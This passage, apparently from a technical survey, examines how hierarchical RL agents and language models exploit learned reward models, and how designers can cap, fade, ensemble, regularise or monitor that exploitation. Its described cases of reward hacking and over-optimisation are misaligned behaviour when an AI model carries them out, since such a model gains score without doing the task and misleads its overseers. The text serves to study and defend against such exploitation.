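Zhou and colleagues argue that a hierarchy makes an agent less sensitive to noisy preferences. In MENTOR, the reward model's scores affect only the choice of subgoals. The low-level policy gets its reward for reaching the subgoal, which the program can check exactly, so errors in the reward model can't cause it to learn strange ways of moving. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend against using human preferences at the low level. If the high-level policy learns to choose bad subgoals, the designer can retrain it and keep the low-level policy's skills.

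This protects the low-level movements but not the high-level plan. If the high-level policy sends a robot to the wrong room, the robot fails however well it walks, and a competent low-level policy can make it reach the wrong room more reliably.

A short list of subgoals protects in a different way. With five equally good options and errors of 0.1, the top score is inflated by about 0.12, half as much as with 100 options. A judge can also compare all ten pairs from a list of five, which leaves no unfamiliar subgoals for the policy to find. HhP starts with a short list but loses some of this protection as the list grows.

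Subgoals may also be easier to judge than movements, because people can think about places without following every joint. The evidence is mixed. In their robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons of single frames than of clips to get the same results. People also took a while to work out what was happening in very short clips. MENTOR's comparisons of single decisions resemble the frames, while PIPER's sequences of subgoals resemble the clips. But a subgoal covers much more of the task than a single frame does, so the finding may not apply to subgoals.

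### What MENTOR's and PIPER's success rates can show

Singh and colleagues measured success by whether the robot completed the task, not by the learned score. PIPER's success rates of more than 50% on difficult tasks therefore rule out the worst case, in which the high-level policy collects learned reward and ignores the goal. PIPER also did much better than a single-level agent trained on the same kind of labels. If the hierarchy did increase exploitation, its other benefits outweighed the harm in these tasks.

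The success rates can't show why PIPER's remaining attempts failed. The high-level policy may have chosen an overrated subgoal, the low-level policy may have dropped the block, or the agent may not have explored enough. Telling these apart would require checking whether the learned score kept rising after the success rate levelled off, but the paper's main text doesn't plot the two together. PIPER's labels also came from the task's success check, so its results provide no evidence about exploiting human judges.

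MENTOR's success rates are even less informative about exploitation, because Zhou and colleagues tested the low-level policy on its own. A high-level policy could exploit the reward model and still set subgoals that taught the low-level policy to reach the final goal. When they removed the distance limit, the rush to subgoals in the goal's room came from a badly constructed reward rather than errors in the model, which scored those subgoals roughly as the script was designed to. A failure that occurs only in some runs, like the endless volleys in Pong, might not have appeared in their single runs with human labels.

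Zhou and colleagues' Four Rooms task would suit a direct test, because the script that labels the pairs also scores every position. Researchers could train reward models on different numbers of the script's labels, train a high-level policy on each model, and plot the learned score and the script's score for the chosen subgoals during training. If the learned score kept rising while the script's score fell, the policy would be exploiting errors in the model. Giving a single-level agent the same number of labels would show whether the hierarchy reduces or worsens this exploitation. Detecting labels that reward appearances would also require people, with one group labeling subgoals from pictures and another checking whether the finished task is what they wanted.

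## Limiting exploitation and what each method costs

As discussed earlier, potential-based shaping repairs a badly constructed bonus, labels from recent episodes correct the scores of subgoals the policy has started to choose, and rewards that never rise above zero remove the gain from repetition. Designers can also shrink the learned reward, phase it out, rely on it less where it is uncertain, or restrict what it can influence. Each of these usually slows learning or reduces the chance of finding better behaviour than the labels describe. If the judge prefers behaviour that only looks good, the correction has to come from another source, such as the environment reward.

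### Keeping the bonus small

A cap on the bonus protects against endless collecting. Suppose every decision in the four-room example earns a bonus between 0 and b. At a discount of 0.9, an endless loop earns at most

b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = 10b

The direct route earns at least its environment reward of 0.81, so no loop can beat it if b is below 0.081. The same cap keeps shorter detours from beating it here, because each extra decision reduces environment reward by at least 0.081. The cap works whatever the scores are, so it protects against wrong scores and misleading labels as well as a badly constructed bonus.

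To set the cap, the designer has to know roughly how long the task takes. For a reward of R after T decisions and a discount of γ, the cap is (1 − γ) × γ^(T−1) × R. For a ten-decision task with a reward of 1, the cap is 0.039 at a discount of 0.9 and 0.009 at 0.99.

The agent may learn little from bonuses this small. Scaling the scores to fit under 0.08 shrinks the difference between C and B from 0.3 to 0.024. With MENTOR's entropy term, a policy would choose C only 1.3 times as often as B, compared with 20 times before. The designer could shrink the entropy term too, but an error of a few hundredths in the value estimates would still reverse the ranking. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as HhP does, would make the small bonuses large again and remove the protection.

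The cap also doesn't help a robot that has never reached D. The bonus is the only reward that robot has received, so it can still learn to loop, and only exploration will get it out of the loop.

In language-model training, Fu and colleagues (2025) use a bound for a different purpose in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Each answer earns

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − score of a reference answer)))

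An answer that scores 3 points above the reference earns a reward of 0.95, and one that scores 6 above earns 0.998. The model therefore gains almost nothing from a wildly inflated score, but it also gains little from an answer that really is that much better. Fu and colleagues trained on one dataset of human comparisons and one labelled by a language model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, their method's win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than those of the other reward-shaping methods they tried.

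A high-level policy can accumulate this reward because it receives it at every decision, whereas a language model receives it only once per answer. Although MENTOR's scores never exceed 1, naming D forever was still worth 10 in the example.

### Fading the bonus out

Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), the method Behboudian and colleagues propose, uses advice early in training and then withdraws it. The agent keeps two sets of value estimates. It learns one from the environment reward alone and the other from the advice alone, and picks the action with the highest

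environment value + ξ × advice value

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches 0 after C episodes. From then on, the agent acts on values that never included the advice. A learning algorithm that would eventually find the best policy from the environment reward can still do so, however bad the advice was.

In the four-room example, suppose the advice is the score of the room named, and the robot has learned both sets of values for the direct route. In A, naming D has an advice value of 2.66 and an environment value of 0.729, while naming B has an advice value of 1.84 and an environment value of 0.81. The robot chooses B only once ξ drops below about 0.1, so if C is 50, the advice misleads it for about 45 episodes.

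Behboudian and colleagues wrote the advice for their experiments by hand. On the two-by-two grid where the earlier method failed, PIES found the best route even when the advice pointed away from the goal. They also tested PIES with good advice on a 20-by-20 grid and on balancing a pole on a cart. On the larger grid, the advice rewarded moves right or down, towards the goal in the far corner. For the pole, it rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. PIES learned faster than an agent without advice in both tasks, over 50 runs on the grid and 30 with the pole.

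However, the researchers chose C to suit the advice, using 5 for bad advice and 50 for good on the small grid. Someone training a reward model on new labels doesn't know in advance whether its advice will be good or bad. If the fade is too slow, bad scores waste training time. If it is too fast, the bonus may disappear before the agent has found any environment reward, in which case the remaining values are all 0.

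That second risk is serious in the tasks where a bonus is most useful. Forbes and colleagues tested PIES in Montezuma's Revenge, and it was among the methods that failed to beat the plain curiosity bonus. They argue that their own method did better partly because it can keep the bonus for as long as the agent needs it.

A high-level policy could use PIES by learning separate values for the environment reward and the reward model's scores. New labels would then change only the values learned from the scores. MENTOR and PIPER would first have to bring the environment reward back into high-level learning, because otherwise the high-level policy would have no reward to learn from once the scores faded.

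### Asking several reward models

Designers can reduce errors on unfamiliar subgoals by training several reward models on the same labels, each from different random starting weights. The models tend to agree where they have seen many comparisons and to differ elsewhere. The program can then pay

reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

or, more cautiously, the lowest score any of the models gives.

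Suppose five reward models score D at 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, and score a cupboard that nobody has compared at 1.6, 0.4, 1.5, 0.2 and 1.3. Both average 1.0. Subtracting λ times the variance, with λ = 1, reduces D's bonus to 0.996 and the cupboard's to 0.66. Using the lowest score instead gives bonuses of 0.9 and 0.2.

Coste and colleagues (2023) tested both rules on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. When the program picked the best of many answers, the cautious rules almost eliminated over-optimisation. With reinforcement learning, the rules reduced it, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented it.

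Penalizing disagreement between reward models works only if the models make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that groups of reward models did better than single ones, and better still when the models differed in their pretraining. Some exploitation remained because every model in the group shared the same error. For example, if the judge's labels favour the alcove that looks close to D on the map, all five models may score it at 1.2, and the penalty is then 0.

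*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward hacking in language models, notes that groups of reward models take a lot of compute at that scale. Reward models for subgoals are tiny by comparison. MENTOR's has 140,000 of the system's 1.2 million parameters, so four more would add about 45% to the total, and the system would still be small.

For a high-level policy, the bigger drawback is lost exploration. Before anyone has compared D with other rooms, the models' predictions may differ as much for D as for the cupboard, and the penalty discourages the policy from choosing either. The policy may then stay among familiar subgoals and never produce the comparisons that would reduce this uncertainty. HhP instead uses uncertainty to decide when to ask for a label. A designer could do both, penalizing an uncertain subgoal and also sending it to the judge.

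### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another option is to limit how far optimisation moves the policy. The usual objective, which Beigi and colleagues give for language models, is to maximize

average score − β × KL divergence from the trusted policy

For a single decision, the best policy under this objective chooses each subgoal with a probability proportional to

trusted policy's probability × exp(score / β)

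Suppose the trusted policy chooses D 30% of the time and the cupboard 1%, and the reward model wrongly scores the cupboard at 2 and D at 1. The new policy still chooses D about four times as often as the cupboard when β is 0.5, but it chooses the cupboard more than 700 times as often as D when β is 0.1. The penalty protects against errors on subgoals the trusted policy rarely chooses if β is large compared with the errors.

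The same penalty also holds back real improvements. If the cupboard did deserve its score, the policy with β at 0.5 would still mostly ignore it. Beigi and colleagues write that such penalties often make the trained language model worse. Gao and colleagues tried one in their over-optimisation experiments. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the learned score but produced no measurable gain in true reward. They compare its effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may depend on their settings.

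*Correlated Proxies* proposes limiting the change in which states the agent visits, because a small change in its choices can lead it to completely different states. This is a particular concern at the high level, where each subgoal determines the state from which the high level makes its next decision. Laidlaw and colleagues report that this limit reduced reward hacking more than the usual penalty on changes in choices did in four settings, including language-model training.

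The harder problem for a robot is finding a trusted policy to stay close to. Language models start from a network that already writes sensible text, whereas a new high-level policy chooses subgoals more or less at random. MENTOR's entropy term amounts to staying close to a policy that chooses every subgoal equally often. PIPER builds its trusted policy from the low-level policy's value estimates, so it favours subgoals that are easy to reach. Neither trusted policy is based on which subgoals are useful, so staying close to it limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't help the agent choose a better subgoal.

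### Keeping the learned score out of the low level

MENTOR uses the learned reward model's score only at the high level and rewards the low-level policy only for reaching subgoals. Zhou and colleagues conclude that errors in the reward model don't affect the low-level policy. They add that the errors don't affect final performance either, because the low-level policy completes the tasks on its own during testing.

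The conclusion is right about the low-level reward, which contains no learned score, and right that an error introduced after training would do no harm, because the high-level policy is no longer used. But during training, the scores influence which subgoals the low-level policy practises. If the reward model in the four-room example overrates B, the high-level policy may keep sending the robot back and forth between A and B. The low-level policy then gets no practice at reaching D and will probably fail when tested on it.

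Hindsight relabelling reduces this problem for places the robot reaches by accident, but not for places it never reaches. Exploitation could also distort MENTOR's distance limit. The limit rises when the low-level policy reaches enough of the chosen subgoals, so a high-level policy that chose easy, useless ones would meet that condition every time.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the reward model affects final performance. Removing human feedback and the distance limit slowed training and lowered performance. In one run per task, agents trained on human labels also achieved better final performance than agents trained without feedback. If having no useful reward model lowers final performance, a sufficiently bad one should too.

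In MENTOR's tests with human labels, the reward models were 75 to 80% accurate on their own training data, and the agents still learned the tasks. This is fair evidence that MENTOR tolerates that error rate, but it doesn't show what would happen if the errors steered the robot away from part of the map.

The main drawback of having the low-level policy act alone is that it must complete the whole task without intermediate targets, so the method can't be used for tasks too long for that policy to learn. PIPER's low-level policy pursues each subgoal for only a short time, so its high-level policy has to keep choosing subgoals during testing, and any errors the high-level policy has learned can still affect the results. MENTOR also needs more computation. In FetchPush, its first 1,000 episodes took 18.6 minutes, compared with 10.8 for HER, and it has 2.6 times as many parameters. Zhou and colleagues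 consider this worthwhile because MENTOR learned the task more than three times as fast.

### Training the high-level policy directly on comparisons

A hierarchical agent with a reward model has three networks learning at once, each depending on the others. *DIPPER* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) removes the reward model by training the high-level policy with direct preference optimization, which computes the policy's loss directly from preference labels.

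The method starts from the formula for staying close to a trusted policy. If the best policy chooses each subgoal with a probability proportional to the trusted probability times exp(score / β), then rearranging gives

score = β × log(policy's probability / trusted probability) + constant

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only differences between scores, so the constant cancels:

P(1 over 2) = σ(β × log(π₁ / ref₁) − β × log(π₂ / ref₂))

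Here π₁ and π₂ are the policy's probabilities for the two subgoals, ref₁ and ref₂ are the trusted policy's, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Training adjusts the policy to make these predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The policy's own probabilities serve as the reward model.

Singh and colleagues use a trusted policy that chooses each subgoal with probability proportional to exp(m × (V − V*)). V and V* are the low-level policy's current and best possible values for the subgoal, and m sets how much their difference counts. This favours subgoals the low-level policy has already mastered.

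The later version, *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, puts the same adjustment straight into the loss and extends it to sequences of decisions:

loss = −log σ(S₁ − S₂), where S is the sum of β × log π − λ × (V − V*) over a sequence

Sequence 1 is the preferred one. Because finding V* takes a lot of computation, the program replaces it with the value estimate after a few extra training steps.

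If a judge prefers one subgoal to another 57% of the time, their scores differ by 0.3. When β is 0.1 and the low-level policy has mastered both subgoals, the trained policy chooses the preferred one 20 times as often as the other, the same ratio that MENTOR's entropy formula gives. If the low-level policy is still 2 points short of its best on the preferred subgoal and λ is 0.1, the ratio falls to 2.7.

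The extension to sequences assumes that both sequences start in the same state with the same goal, because otherwise the value of the starting state doesn't cancel. In the four-room example, a sequence that starts in C is more likely to reach D than one that starts in A, whatever the policy names, so comparing the two would credit the policy for a lucky start. The block and goal positions in the pushing and pick-and-place tasks are random during training, so the program would need to pair sequences with the same starting state and goal. The extension also assumes that each decision leads to one fixed next state, but the listed settings include taking a random action 20% of the time.

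The first version of the DIPPER paper presents the method as a way to learn from human preferences and shows a human annotator in its diagram. The experiments in the later version used no human labels. For about 10,000 pairs of sequences per task, a program counted how many attempts in each sequence ended at the final goal and labeled the sequence with more as preferred. A person taking ten seconds per pair would need about 28 hours to label the pairs for one task.

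The later version's experiments cover a maze, pick-and-place, pushing and a kitchen task, with five seeds each. As in PIPER's tests, the low-level policy also learned from one human demonstration in every task except the maze. DIPPER did better than both a single-level agent trained with direct preference optimization and a version of itself without the V term. Levy and colleagues' method and two other hierarchical methods beat it in the maze but did much worse in the other three tasks. The paper claims improvements of up to 40% over the best earlier methods.

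The DIPPER paper reports that DIPPER beat a version of PIPER without hindsight relabelling in all four tasks. In the PIPER paper's own tests, removing relabelling had made PIPER much slower at pushing and at pick-and-place, so the comparison is weak evidence of how DIPPER would do against the complete system. The DIPPER paper does not settle whether direct preference optimization copes better with unfamiliar states than a reward model does.

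Removing the reward model does not correct the labels. In the earlier example of the gripper that hides the target, suppose 90% of comparisons favour hovering. With β at 1 and no adjustment for V, the policy that best fits these labels hovers nine times as often as it chooses the alternative. The block still doesn't move, and the failure comes from the labels rather than from an error in a separate network.

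Training can also leave errors on subgoals that nobody compared. The loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected subgoals, so both probabilities can fall together. Suppose the policy chooses B and C 30% of the time each, and C is labelled as better. Training could lower B to 1% and C to 20%. The ratio of C to B rises from 1 to 20, as intended, but the share of choices going to subgoals outside the comparison also rises, from 40% to 79%.

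The trusted policy does not limit how far the trained policy moves from it when the labels are unanimous. If the same subgoal wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the losing subgoal's probability approaches 0, whatever the values of β and λ. Labels from a program are often unanimous, so the designer has to stop training early or limit the probabilities in some other way.

### Detecting exploitation

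The designer can't detect errors in the learned score from the score alone, so they also need measures not used in training. The two most useful are task success and new human comparisons. If the designer records both regularly alongside the learned score, comparing how the three change helps to identify the fault.

| What happens as the learned return rises | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Success falls, and people agree with the scores of individual subgoals | Badly constructed bonus |
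| Success falls, and people disagree with the scores of the subgoals the policy now chooses | Errors on unfamiliar subgoals |
| Success falls, people shown the usual pictures agree with the scores, and people who can inspect the result disagree | Labels that reward appearances |

To check the reward model, the designer can ask people to compare subgoals chosen by the current policy with subgoals chosen by an earlier copy. If the model scores the current subgoals 1 point higher, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer them 73% of the time. If people prefer them in only half of 100 comparisons, the model is overrating them, because the result is 23 percentage points below the prediction and chance would shift it by only about 5. The designer should keep these labels out of the training data until the check is finished.

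Estimating a success rate reliably takes more episodes than researchers often use. Zhou and colleagues evaluated their agents over 50 tests. With 50 episodes at each of two checkpoints, a fall from 80% to 70% is barely larger than the typical chance variation of about 9 points. With 300 episodes at each, that variation is under 4 points. In a system like MENTOR, the designer should also run some tests with the high-level policy choosing the subgoals, because testing only the low-level policy can fail to reveal a bad plan.

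The later DIPPER paper proposes two further measures of whether the low-level policy can reach its subgoals: the average distance between the chosen subgoal and the state reached, and the low-level policy's estimated value for the chosen subgoals. A high-level policy that always chose the robot's current position as the subgoal would score perfectly on both, so designers should read them together with task success.

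Beigi and colleagues' method trains a network to distinguish a language model's answers after preference training from its answers before, and so recovers a reward that would explain the change. It then breaks that reward into many small features and flags those that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of hacking. Given one hacked answer and one normal one, the method ranked them correctly 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 58 to 79% for a simple threshold on the reward model's score. But it needs known examples of hacking, so it may miss a kind of exploitation that nobody has noticed.

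The first step is easier for a high-level policy because the program already has the probability of each subgoal. Dividing that probability by the one from an earlier copy of the policy shows which subgoals training has come to favour. A person can then look at the few subgoals with the largest ratios.

Task success can also be misleading, as it was when Motif's agents hallucinated the oracle, so someone should watch a sample of the episodes counted as successes, especially after the success rate jumps.
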